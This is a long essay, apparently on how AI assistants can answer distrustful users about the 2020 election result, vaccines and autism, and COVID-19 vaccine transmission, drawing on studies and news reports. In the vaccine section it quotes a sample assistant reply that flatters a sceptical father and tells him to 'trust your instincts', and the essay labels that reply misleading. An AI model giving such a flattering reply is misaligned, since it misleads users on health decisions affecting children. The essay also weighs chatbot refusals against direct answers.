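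Refusing can also cost more trust than answering. Take a man who starts with the same probabilities as the father in the vaccine example, except that his claim is that the election was stolen. He also thinks that a reliable assistant would decline such a question 10% of the time, while one under political orders would decline 60% of the time and otherwise deny the claim, whatever the truth was. Bayes' rule then gives:

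| | Trust in the assistant | Belief that the election was stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Before he asks | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| After it denies the claim | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| After it declines to answer | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The user loses more trust in the assistant when it refuses to answer than when it denies that the election was stolen, and he remains as certain as ever that it was stolen. If he also suspects that officials go quiet when the truth embarrasses them, a refusal will make him even more certain.

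These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how often he expects a reliable assistant to decline. If he thought it would decline just as often as one under orders, the refusal would leave his trust at 0.50, which is roughly the passport clerk's position. A service might get this result if it announced from the start that it never discusses elections and applied the rule every time. America.gov couldn't, because people had already seen it answer the question.

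Several journalists took the refusals as concealment. Legum called the chatbot "censored", Raw Story's headline called it "reprogrammed", and the headline on Weissert's article said the White House had made it stop answering. None of them showed that anyone had ordered the change. Dale was more careful and wrote that the administration "appears" to have changed it. Most of these reactions came from people who already distrusted Trump. His supporters may instead have seen the refusals as fixing a fault in the first answers.

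Answering also has political drawbacks. The Straits Times reports that Democratic senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of the reply naming Biden and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". But the refusals made headlines too, so declining did not keep the chatbot out of politics. A service that must decline could at least link to the official tally, so the user gets the record without commentary.

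### Whether chatbots get elections right

A developer might also want its assistant to decline because the assistant could make mistakes. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, they asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. For each state, 15 of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, such as how to vote by mail. The other five were leading questions with false or misleading claims, such as claims about non-citizens voting or rigged machines.

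The models refuted the claims in 91% of responses to the leading questions in English and 89% in Spanish. They endorsed the claims in 4 of 300 English responses and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the remaining responses were ambiguous, and Meta's and Google's models hedged most often. All six models did better on specific past fraud claims, which journalists have covered heavily, than on vaguer worries. Five failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina.

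They were much less reliable on ordinary questions about voting, where 29% of answers in English and 45% in Spanish were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for election day. So if fear of mistakes justifies caution, it does so for deadlines and identification rules, which change often and differ between states, rather than for the 2020 result, which won't change. A voter who gets a deadline wrong can lose the chance to vote, so it is useful to send that voter to the state's election office.

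De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, with no earlier conversation, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces (APIs) rather than the apps that voters use. Another language model judged whether each false claim had been refuted, and analysts checked 5% of its judgements. The researchers call their results a best case, because a user who keeps pushing might get a weaker answer. They measured only what the models wrote, so the test can't show whether anyone believed it.

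### Whether a correct answer changes anyone's mind

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) did measure belief. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and explaining what is wrong with it before they see it in full. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, the researchers recruited 5,432 registered American voters and randomly assigned them to a warning or to neutral material on another subject, such as making a plan to vote. About nine in ten got the material through a scripted chatbot conversation, and the rest read an article. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both. All participants then read two published articles that spread rumours, either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls.

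Participants rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. Before the experiment, Democrats averaged about 2.5, independents 4.4 and Republicans 7.0. Reading the rumours raised agreement by about 0.19 points among people who had seen the neutral material, while agreement fell by about 0.13 points among those who had seen a warning, so the warning's effect was 0.32 points. About a week later, after the election, 4,385 of the participants answered again, and the effect was 0.20 points.

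The group that got neutral material is the study's closest match to users whose chatbot declines to answer. They talked to an AI about something else and then encountered the rumour without help. The comparison suggests that answering does some good, and the first effect was in the same direction for Republicans as for everyone else. But nobody in the study asked a question and got a refusal, so it doesn't show how a refusal affects trust in the assistant.

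The effects are also small. A drop of a third of a point would leave the average Republican at nearly 7, still inclined to believe the rumour. The chatbot initially raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but by the second survey the effect was only 0.08 points, small enough to be chance. By then Trump had won, which raised Republicans' confidence far more than the chatbot had. The researchers tested rumours about voter rolls and non-citizens, and somebody who has believed for six years that the 2020 election was stolen may be harder to persuade.

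People who read the article changed their beliefs about as much as those who talked to the chatbot, though with only 624 people in the article group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The two formats contained nearly the same information. If that information caused most of the change, a short reply with the right facts may help about as much as a long discussion.

A chatbot could also leave people worse informed than if they had looked things up themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied this in trials with 2,858 people in the UK, 1,147 of whom took part in a comparison with web search (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*). Each person in the comparison researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice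 and COVID-19) using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated true and false statements before and after.

Chatbot users and search engine users both ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount. In the units of the researchers' statistical model, doing the research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences under 0.05 as negligible. The plausible range for the difference between chatbot and search ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so the trial rules out a large difference but not a small one. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20.

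The other 1,711 people used GPT-4o, either in its standard form or with instructions to flatter the user's views or argue for one side. The instructions made no clear difference to what people believed. That is reassuring, but the sessions were short, the models are now old, and none of the four topics was election fraud. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* also warns that newer models may behave differently.

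Looking things up with a chatbot or a search engine did not clearly change how much people trusted institutions, experts or the media. An assistant may therefore be able to correct a user's factual mistakes without increasing their trust in the people who certified the facts.

### The evidence on 2020, and an answer

Someone who believes the election was stolen won't be persuaded by the fact that officials certified it. Weissert reports for the AP that repeated audits and recounts found no significant fraud, and that Trump's own administration said the election was clean. The most useful of these checks are those run by people who wanted Trump to win, or at least belonged to his party, because they had little reason to favour Biden.

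Georgia, whose chief election official was a Republican, counted about five million paper ballots by hand and found that Biden had won. Some Trump supporters now regard that official as a traitor, so Arizona may be a better example. Republicans in its state senate had the ballots of Maricopa County, the state's largest, recounted by a company whose chief executive had promoted claims that the election was stolen. The company found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump. It also questioned thousands of ballots on other grounds, and county officials rebutted those claims. In Wisconsin, Trump's campaign paid for recounts in two counties, and Biden gained 87 votes. In Michigan, a Republican-led state senate committee investigated for months and found no evidence of widespread fraud.

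Trump and his allies also filed more than 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them. Judges dismissed many of the suits on procedural grounds, so sceptics are partly right when they reply, as they often do, that the judges never looked at the evidence. But other judges ruled on the substance. Brett Ludwig, a federal judge in Wisconsin whom Trump had appointed, wrote that Trump had had the chance to make his case and had "lost on the merits". An assistant that leaves out the procedural dismissals gives the user an easy reason to stop listening.

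A good answer should also admit, as America.gov's did on its first day, that some people committed election crimes. It should name the winner at the start, because a user who is testing the assistant will notice if it puts that off. Nobody has tested the answer below on people who think the election was stolen, and the small effects in Linegar and colleagues' experiment suggest that it would convince few of them straight away. It does give them something they can look up:

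> Joe Biden won, by 306 electoral votes to 232. Georgia's Republican election chief oversaw a hand count of about five million paper ballots, and Arizona's Republican senators ordered a recount of the state's largest county. Biden came out ahead in both. Trump and his allies lost nearly all of their 60-odd lawsuits. Many failed on procedural grounds, but some failed after judges, including one Trump had appointed, ruled on the substance. Some people did vote illegally, but nobody has found nearly enough cases to change the result. If one claim in particular convinced you, I can show you where to check it.

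## "Do vaccines cause autism?" after the CDC changed its answer

Until November 2025, an assistant could support a plain "no" to the father's question by linking to the CDC. Good Morning America quotes the old version of the agency's page as saying that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". On 19 November the CDC replaced it with a page that casts doubt on that answer, so an assistant that still relies on the agency will now get the opposite result.

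### What changed and who changed it

The new page, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, opens by calling the agency's earlier denial of a link "not an evidence-based claim". The reason it gives is that studies "have not ruled out" that the vaccines given to babies could lead to autism. The agency also says that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link, and that federal agencies spread the old statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy".

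Kennedy told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, as Swenson (2025) reported for the AP. CDC career staff had no part in it and did not know about it, according to press reports cited in FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the heading was kept because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician whose committee vote Kennedy had needed to become health secretary. Other pages on the CDC's site still said that studies had found no link, as Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) pointed out.

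By September 2026 the footnote no longer mentioned Cassidy. It now contains a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. In July, Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that Cassidy would back the nominee for CDC director after the agency changed its statement, although the "not evidence-based" line was still there.

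The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy heads and which includes the CDC, has been looking for the causes of autism for more than a year. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that HHS had produced no evidence against vaccines by August 2026. That month, Trump ordered a cut in recommended childhood vaccines anyway and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism.

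### Why the assistant can't cite the agency

People on both sides now have reason to doubt the CDC. A sceptic can read on the agency's own site that it used to tell the public something unproven to keep them vaccinating. Someone who accepts the vaccine research can see that a politician overrode the agency's scientists. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information.

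The father has no more reason to trust another authority the assistant might cite, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, than he had to trust the old CDC. He can check a single study, but he can't easily check the Academy president's count of more than 40 high-quality studies involving over 5.6 million people.

The CDC's change may make an assistant's "no" more credible. In the earlier example, the father suspected that an unreliable assistant would be an official mouthpiece and would always deny the autism claim, so a denial cut his trust from 0.50 to 0.21. A mouthpiece for today's CDC would probably not deny it. If he puts the chance that it would at 0.1, a denial raises his trust to 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.05) = 0.72. But if he suspects the assistant of speaking for drug companies or doctors, who still deny the claim, his trust falls to 0.21 as before.

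### What the studies found

The suspicion about MMR began with a 1998 paper in the Lancet by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. It described 12 children with developmental and bowel problems and reported that the parents of most of them linked the problems to the vaccine. It had no comparison group of unvaccinated children, so it could not have shown that the vaccine caused them even if every detail had been right. The journalist Brian Deer later found that the paper misreported the children's medical histories and that lawyers preparing to sue vaccine makers had been paying Wakefield. The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010.

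The retraction removes the original reason for suspecting MMR, but it isn't evidence that the vaccine is harmless, and some sceptics see it as censorship. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated children are better evidence. In one of the largest, published in 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues used Denmark's national registers to follow 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism.

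The study found a hazard ratio of 0.93, which is the rate of new autism diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children of the same age, adjusted for other differences between the groups. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 2 would mean that vaccinated children were diagnosed at twice the rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.02. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio, provided that chance was the only source of error.

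Anyone with a calculator can roughly reproduce that interval. It depends mainly on the number of autism cases in each group, here about 6,000 among the vaccinated (*a*) and 500 among the unvaccinated (*b*):

ln(hazard ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

This gives −0.073 ± 0.091, or 0.85 to 1.02 after converting back from logarithms. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unvaccinated group, which has only 500 cases because nearly all Danish children get the vaccine.

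At the upper end of the interval, the vaccine would raise the risk of autism by 2%. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis by the end of the study, or 100 in every 10,000, so a 2% increase would mean about two extra cases per 10,000 children. The data are also compatible with no effect or a small reduction, but not with MMR causing a large share of autism cases.

A confidence interval doesn't account for bias. Parents who notice early signs of autism may put off the vaccine, which would move autistic children into the unvaccinated group and make the vaccine look safer than it is. Hviid and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analyzing children with autistic siblings, whose parents would be the most watchful, and found no increase in autism after vaccination among them. Anjali Jain and colleagues had found the same in 2015 among American children with autistic older siblings.

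Hviid also worked on a 2025 study, led by Niklas Andersson, of the aluminium salts that some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. It compared more than 1.2 million Danish children by how much aluminium they had received from vaccines by age two. Each extra milligram was associated with a slightly lower rate of neurodevelopmental disorders, which include autism.

| Study | Children | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
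|---|---|---|---|
| Hviid and colleagues, 2019 | 657,461 in Denmark | MMR or no MMR | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) for autism |
| Andersson and colleagues, 2025 | about 1.2 million in Denmark | each extra milligram of aluminium | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) for any neurodevelopmental disorder |

The aluminium interval lies entirely below 1, probably because children who were already unwell got fewer vaccines, rather than because aluminium protects children. Such a bias could also hide a small increase in risk. Only about 1% of the children had received no aluminium, so the study provides better evidence on the effect of different doses than on the effect of some aluminium compared with none.

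### "Have not ruled out"

HHS is right that studies have not ruled out every possible effect, but no study could. Even if MMR has no effect, a study 100 times as large as the Danish one, which would need more than a thousand years of Danish births, would still give a confidence interval for the relative risk of about 0.99 to 1.01. If that makes it unscientific to say that vaccines don't cause autism, it is also unscientific to say so about any common food or toy. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor, told FactCheck.org that the CDC might as well complain that nobody has proved ghosts don't exist. His logic is sound, but a father who already feels that experts look down on him may hear only the mockery. Telling him how large an effect the data have not ruled out makes the same point and is more informative.

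HHS also objects that the MMR studies are all retrospective and observational, and so "cannot prove causation". The researchers did not randomly assign children to get the vaccine, and doing so now would be unethical because it would deliberately leave some children unprotected against measles. The retrospective design is less of a weakness than it sounds. Danish clinics recorded vaccinations when they gave them, before anyone knew which children would be diagnosed with autism, so parents' memories could not distort the record.

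The department applies a much looser standard to evidence that vaccines cause autism. Its page cites a 2014 study that compared the amount of aluminium in the vaccine schedule with the number of autism cases over time. This is an ecological study, which compares overall trends without checking whether the children who got more aluminium were the ones who developed autism. Many things besides aluminium rose over those decades, and the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Countering false and misleading claims about Tylenol and autism from the top* attributes most of the rise in diagnoses over the past 25 years to broader diagnostic criteria and greater awareness. An ecological study is weaker evidence than observational studies of individual children, so it can't show that vaccines are dangerous if those studies can't show that they are safe.

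Another objection, and a fair one, is that the vaccine might harm a vulnerable minority of children without affecting the average. Studies of siblings address only one such minority. But any children made autistic by the vaccine would still count among the vaccinated cases, so the limit of about two extra cases per 10,000 in the Danish data applies to all vulnerable groups together, including unidentified ones, unless MMR prevented autism in other children or bias hid the difference.

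HHS adds that Danish results may not apply to the United States, where children follow a different vaccine schedule. This objection is weak for MMR, since American studies found the same thing. Hviid told FactCheck.org that he saw no reason why his results would not apply there. The objection is stronger for the aluminium study. For example, Denmark does not routinely give infants the hepatitis B vaccine, so the study provides little evidence about that vaccine.

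The department also found a worrying number in the aluminium study's supplementary material, a 67% higher rate of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. The number is real, but it concerns one diagnosis, with few cases, in part of the study period, and the main analysis found nothing similar. The editor of the journal that published the study said that its secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons. Even if aluminium had no effect, about 5% of those, or 27, would be expected to look statistically significant by chance, roughly half of them in the direction of harm. The full set of results is therefore much better evidence than the one figure.

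The CDC's own page describes official reviewers reading two of the studies it says health authorities ignored, and explaining why they gave them little weight. One study relied on side-effect reports that anyone can submit and had no unvaccinated children for comparison. The other, on hepatitis B vaccine given in the first month of life, relied on parents' survey answers. A petitioner, Larson, has asked HHS to remove the claim about ignored studies and correct other claims on the page.

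### The vaccines with less evidence

The page has better support for what it says about the vaccines babies get in their first year. It lists seven: those against hepatitis B, polio, rotavirus, influenza, pneumococcus and Hib (a bacterium that can cause meningitis), and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, DTaP. The page correctly quotes the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health and in 2012 called the evidence on DTaP and autism "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link. It also correctly quotes a 2021 government review, which found no new studies and did not change that conclusion.

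"Inadequate" meant that the reviewers had almost no evidence to go on, not that they had seen signs of harm. Researchers have mostly tested these vaccines indirectly, by following up each new theory about how vaccines might cause autism. After MMR, people suspected thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and studies of it involved the hepatitis B, Hib, influenza and diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccines. People then suspected aluminium, which is in the pneumococcal vaccine, DTaP, and some hepatitis B and Hib vaccines. A 2013 study tested the idea that children get too many vaccines too soon, by counting the proteins and sugars in all the vaccines they received in their first two years. None of this work found a link with autism.

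The rotavirus vaccine contains neither thimerosal nor aluminium, so most of these studies don't apply to it. There is no particular reason to suspect it, but an assistant would be wrong to say that the evidence on it is as good as the evidence on MMR. Kennedy makes a similar distinction. Reuters reported that he accepts that large studies of MMR and of thimerosal found no link, but says there are gaps in the research on vaccine safety.

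The answer depends a little on which vaccine the father means. If his daughter is due for MMR, the assistant can tell him that researchers have directly compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children, more than half a million in all. If she is two months old, it should tell him that the evidence on the vaccines given at that age is less direct, but that all of it also suggests no link to autism.

### How chatbots have answered

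In October 2026, during an outbreak of more than 1,000 measles cases in the state, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about measles vaccination. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that the chatbot said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, and explained what each ingredient was for. It still cited the CDC for the recommended doses, which is reasonable but could confuse a user who has just read the agency's page on autism.

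The centre's staff then pushed ChatGPT to support refusing the vaccine. When they asked for key papers on the health risks of MMR, it said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted, but it listed none. Ross counts this as a success because the chatbot "did not take the bait". A low-trust user might well think the chatbot was hiding something. MMR does have documented side effects, including fever and, rarely, seizures brought on by fever, and a list of papers about them would have been accurate and useful. ChatGPT did better when asked for a doctor who would accept an unvaccinated child. It found a practice and pointed out that accepting such children is different from signing vaccine exemptions. The test was informal and unscored, so it gives examples rather than a success rate.

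America.gov has a different problem, because it is supposed to answer only from official sources. Gounder (2026), a doctor and epidemiologist, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, which appeared the day after the launch, reports that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite the agencies Kennedy runs. A chatbot built this way can quote its source perfectly and still mislead the father, and if two federal pages disagree, it has no outside evidence to help it choose between them. At an event on launch day, Kennedy said that patients could turn to AI for a second opinion and that it would be far better informed than their doctors, but America.gov can't give a second opinion on the CDC's advice if it may use only government sources.

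The worst results come from an audit in the journal BMJ Open. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 health questions each: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The researchers rated half of the 250 answers problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone who followed it without professional advice to harm or to an ineffective treatment.

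That figure is weak evidence of what the father would be told today. The models are nearly two years old, and the researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. Vaccines were also among the subjects the chatbots handled best, while nutrition and athletic performance were among the worst. The chatbots gave far more bad answers to open-ended questions than to questions with a fixed set of replies, so "do vaccines cause autism?" is probably easier for them than "what are the risks of vaccines?" The finding about references may matter most for a sceptic, because someone who looks up a study and finds that it doesn't exist has a good reason to stop trusting the assistant. References were only 40% complete on average, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

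### Two sides that aren't equal

The auditors also checked for false balance, though the 50% covers every kind of fault they scored. The CDC's new page makes false balance easier to fall into. An assistant could write that the CDC considers the question unresolved while the American Academy of Pediatrics sees no link. That sentence would be accurate and sound fair, but it would leave the father thinking that the experts are split. It would omit that the large studies support the Academy's view, and that the CDC's argument is that those studies don't prove a negative.

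Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested the effect of this kind of writing in 2013 by giving people news articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read an article presenting both positions were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts disagreed, than those who read only the case against a link. The scientific dispute in those articles barely existed, but the CDC and the Academy do disagree, and a user who later found the CDC's page would wonder why an assistant had left that out. The assistant should report the disagreement and then say which side the evidence supports.

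### Three answers to the father

Suppose that the father writes that he stopped believing the health agencies years ago, that even the CDC now admits vaccines might cause autism, and that he wants to know whether they do. An assistant that wants to please him might reply:

An assistant that simply agrees with a distrustful user might give this misleading answer: "You're right to be suspicious. The CDC now admits that studies never ruled out a link, and that it told people otherwise to keep them vaccinating. Thousands of parents saw their children change after their shots, and nobody listened. We just don't know, so trust your instincts." In fact, researchers did investigate parents' concerns, and large studies in several countries found no link between vaccines and autism. The CDC's new wording doesn't change that evidence.

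Much of this is close to accurate, which makes it more persuasive. The CDC did write roughly that, and many parents do report such changes. But the answer is wrong to leave out every study that checked whether those changes were more common in vaccinated children. Unless he suspected the assistant of flattery, the answer would probably pass his test, and he might then skip the vaccine.

An assistant that lectures would get the main fact right:

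> Vaccines do not cause autism. The claim that they do is a thoroughly debunked myth, and spreading it puts vulnerable children at risk. Scientists overwhelmingly agree that vaccines are safe and effective. Trusted sources such as the CDC can tell you more, and it's best to talk to your paediatrician before making any decisions about your child's health.

This answer responds to his question as though he had been spreading a rumour. It cites a consensus he has already said he doesn't accept, but no study he could look up. It also sends him to the CDC, where he will find a page that contradicts the answer. After that, he would have little reason to ask the assistant about his daughter's fever.

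A better answer would be:

> No, the evidence is strongly against it. The CDC did rewrite its page in November 2025, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who ordered the change, accepts that large studies of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine found no link. One you can look up, Hviid and colleagues (2019), followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had the vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who hadn't. No study can show that a risk is exactly zero, but an increase of more than about 2% wouldn't fit those results well. Researchers have studied some of the vaccines babies get in their first year less directly, mostly by testing ingredients such as aluminium, and haven't found a link either. If you're deciding about a particular vaccine, I can go through what researchers have and haven't tested.

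The answer opens with "no", so he doesn't have to guess where the assistant stands. The sentence about the CDC confirms the part of his message that is true. It also quotes Kennedy on a point that goes against Kennedy's own argument, which should count for more with a sceptic than a statement from the Academy. The answer gives him a name, a year and a number to search for the Danish study, and describes the comparison simply enough for him to judge whether it makes sense.

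The sentence about zero risk addresses "not ruled out" before he raises it, without mocking him. That sentence and the one about first-year vaccines both state the study's limits, and in the second the assistant also concedes the strongest point on the CDC's page. An assistant reciting an official line would be unlikely to volunteer that. The closing offer lets him say what he is actually worried about. It replaces the lecture's advice to see a paediatrician, whom he may not have or trust.

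The good answer is longer than the other two, and some people will read only its first line. It might also fail to change his mind, as many corrections did in trials with parents. But if he checks it, he will find that it was accurate.

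## "Did the COVID-19 vaccines stop transmission?": when the sceptic is partly right

On 29 September 2026, at a summit of the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement, which he leads, Kennedy gave an example of a claim that people could use AI to check. "If somebody tells you that a vaccine will prevent transmission and infection", he said, or that you need it to protect your grandmother, AI may tell you that "it actually doesn't do that". Gounder, who quotes the remark, reports that Kennedy also said officials would never again dominate Americans by telling them to defer to experts.

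Kennedy didn't name a vaccine in that passage, but US officials did say such things about the COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. Suppose a woman got two Pfizer doses that spring to protect her grandmother, then caught COVID-19 in the winter and infected her anyway. The woman now asks an assistant whether the vaccines stopped transmission. She remembers what she was told, so an assistant that defends it will rightly fail her test.

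### Whose expertise AI passes on

Doctors objected that Kennedy had misunderstood where AI gets its medical knowledge. *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that AI aggregates the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will help patients understand their health, but he expects it mostly to support doctors' recommendations rather than the contrarian views Kennedy often favours. A spokesperson for Kennedy's department replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of AI, and that the aim was to help people question their health data and make better decisions with their doctors.

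Some of Kennedy's allies were unhappy for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors, who paid up to $300,000 and many of whom got speaking slots. Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who has questioned the safety of mRNA vaccines and served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called it "classic pay-to-play". Moms Across America, whose founder worked on Kennedy's presidential run, campaigns against data centres. A MAHA supporter may therefore suspect an assistant of speaking for the company that built it, and Kennedy's praise may not reassure her.

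Emanuel is broadly right about the models, although an operator can restrict what they draw on. Defend Public Health's *RFK Jr. Wants You to See A Chatbot Not Your Doctor* (2026), an opinion piece by a group critical of Kennedy, cites the paediatrician Paul Offit's complaint that America.gov gives false and biased information about vaccines. But medical expertise and official statements differed on transmission. An assistant that accurately reports the literature will contradict some of what officials said in 2021, and it will also contradict Kennedy if he meant that the vaccines had no effect on transmission.

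### What the trials measured

In the trial that led to the Pfizer vaccine's authorisation, about 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo. Starting a week after the second dose, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group developed COVID-19 symptoms and tested positive. The groups were almost equal in size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of these illnesses (1 − 8/162).

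The researchers counted only people with symptoms, so this figure leaves out silent infections. They also didn't test participants' families or colleagues, which they would have needed to do to measure transmission. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 11 December 2020, it said there was no evidence yet that the vaccine prevented transmission, and no data on how long protection would last.

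In October 2022, a Pfizer executive told a European Parliament committee that the company had started selling its vaccine without testing whether it stopped transmission. Sceptics shared the video as a confession. She was right, but the FDA had published the same fact nearly two years earlier.

### What officials said in 2021

By spring 2021, officials had some evidence that the vaccines reduced transmission, and several of them went well beyond it.

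| Date in 2021 | Who | Statement | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Rochelle Walensky, CDC director | CDC data suggested that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus" | Among about 4,000 workers tested weekly, full vaccination cut infections by 90% |
| 16 May | Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser | Vaccinated people become a "dead end" for the virus | In English homes, vaccinated people who caught the virus were 40–50% less likely to pass it on |
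| 21 July | President Joe Biden | "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations" | The CDC had counted more than 10,000 infections in vaccinated people by the end of April |
| 5 August | Walensky | The vaccines could no longer "prevent transmission" | In a Massachusetts outbreak, infected people had similar amounts of virus whether vaccinated or not |

The CDC backed away from Walensky's first statement within days. The first two statements exaggerated real findings, while Biden's was plainly false when he made it. Walensky's August statement was true if "prevent" meant stopping transmission completely, but many people must have taken it to mean that the vaccines no longer reduced transmission at all.

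CIDRAP's *8 things US pandemic communicators still get wrong*, a commentary from December 2021, lists over-reassuring the public first among health officials' early missteps. *Breaking Trust*, a review of US officials' communication, concludes that they broke nearly all of seven standard rules of risk communication at some point in the pandemic. It cites polling in which 42% of respondents trusted Fauci and 19% trusted Walensky, while trust in doctors and nurses rose. Such polls can't separate the effect of overclaiming from that of lockdowns, school closures or party politics.

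### What later studies found

A vaccine can reduce transmission by making people less likely to catch the virus, and by making those who do catch it less likely to pass it on. The two effects multiply:

relative risk of infecting someone = relative risk of catching the virus × relative risk of passing it on once infected

David Eyre and colleagues measured the second effect using English contact-tracing records for about 146,000 tested contacts of 108,000 infected people. With the Alpha variant, which was common in early 2021, contacts of infected people who had had two Pfizer doses tested positive 0.32 times as often as contacts of unvaccinated infected people. With Delta, which replaced Alpha that summer, the ratio was 0.50. For the AstraZeneca vaccine, the ratios were 0.48 with Alpha and 0.76 with Delta. Three months after the second dose, the benefit against Delta had disappeared for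 AstraZeneca and shrunk substantially for Pfizer.

A smaller British study by Anika Singanayagam and colleagues found no such benefit. Vaccinated people with Delta infected 25% of their household contacts, compared with 23% for unvaccinated people. The study followed only about 200 contacts, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It's also possible that people who live together are exposed for so long that a modest reduction in infectiousness hardly helps.

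Omicron, which spread around the world at the end of 2021, infected vaccinated people much more easily than earlier variants had. Nick Andrews and colleagues found in England that two Pfizer doses reduced symptomatic illness from Omicron by about 66% in the first weeks but by only 9% after six months. A booster raised the reduction to 67%, but it fell to 46% within a few months. Sophia Tan and colleagues found that in California prisons during the Omicron wave, infected prisoners who had been vaccinated were 22% less likely to infect a close contact than those who had not.

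We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much less likely someone with two Pfizer doses was to infect another person. The first row also uses a British survey that found about 80% protection against catching Delta soon after the second dose.

| | Risk of catching it | Risk of passing it on | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, soon after the second dose | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Omicron, six months after the second dose | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

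The reduction therefore fell from about 90% to about 29%. Both numbers are rough, because the estimate combines different populations, uses Andrews's measurements of illness rather than infection, and assumes that vaccinated and unvaccinated people behave alike. A vaccinated woman who believes she is a "dead end" for the virus might visit her grandmother with a cough, so the exaggeration itself could have put some older relatives at risk.

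### Where the sceptic's argument goes wrong

The woman is right that the vaccines didn't stop transmission and that officials told her they would. But if she concludes that they didn't reduce it, she is wrong about 2021, when her own vaccination did a lot to protect her grandmother for a few months. By that winter, Omicron was spreading and the woman's second dose was wearing off, so her vaccination protected her grandmother much less.

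It also doesn't follow that the vaccines were useless, because their effect on severe illness lasted longer. Daniel Feikin and colleagues pooled studies done mostly before Omicron and found that over about six months, protection against infection fell by 21 percentage points and protection against severe disease fell by 10. The grandmother's own doses probably protected her more than her granddaughter's did.

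Some sceptics conclude that vaccine mandates were unjustified. This argument is stronger, because much of the case for mandates rested on protecting others, and that protection turned out to be weaker and shorter than promised. But people also defended mandates as a way to keep hospitals from filling up, and how much pressure the state may put on people for that purpose is partly a question of values, which the transmission data can't settle.

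The weakest inference is that officials who were wrong about transmission must also be wrong about autism. As with Tuskegee, the officials' record is a reason to check their other statements, but it isn't evidence that those statements are false.

### Experiments on candour

Officials who exaggerate usually hope to get more people vaccinated. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reassurance achieves this. The experiments, with more than 13,000 people, about half Danish and half American, compared vague messages about a COVID-19 vaccine with messages that disclosed either the vaccine's good features or its bad ones.

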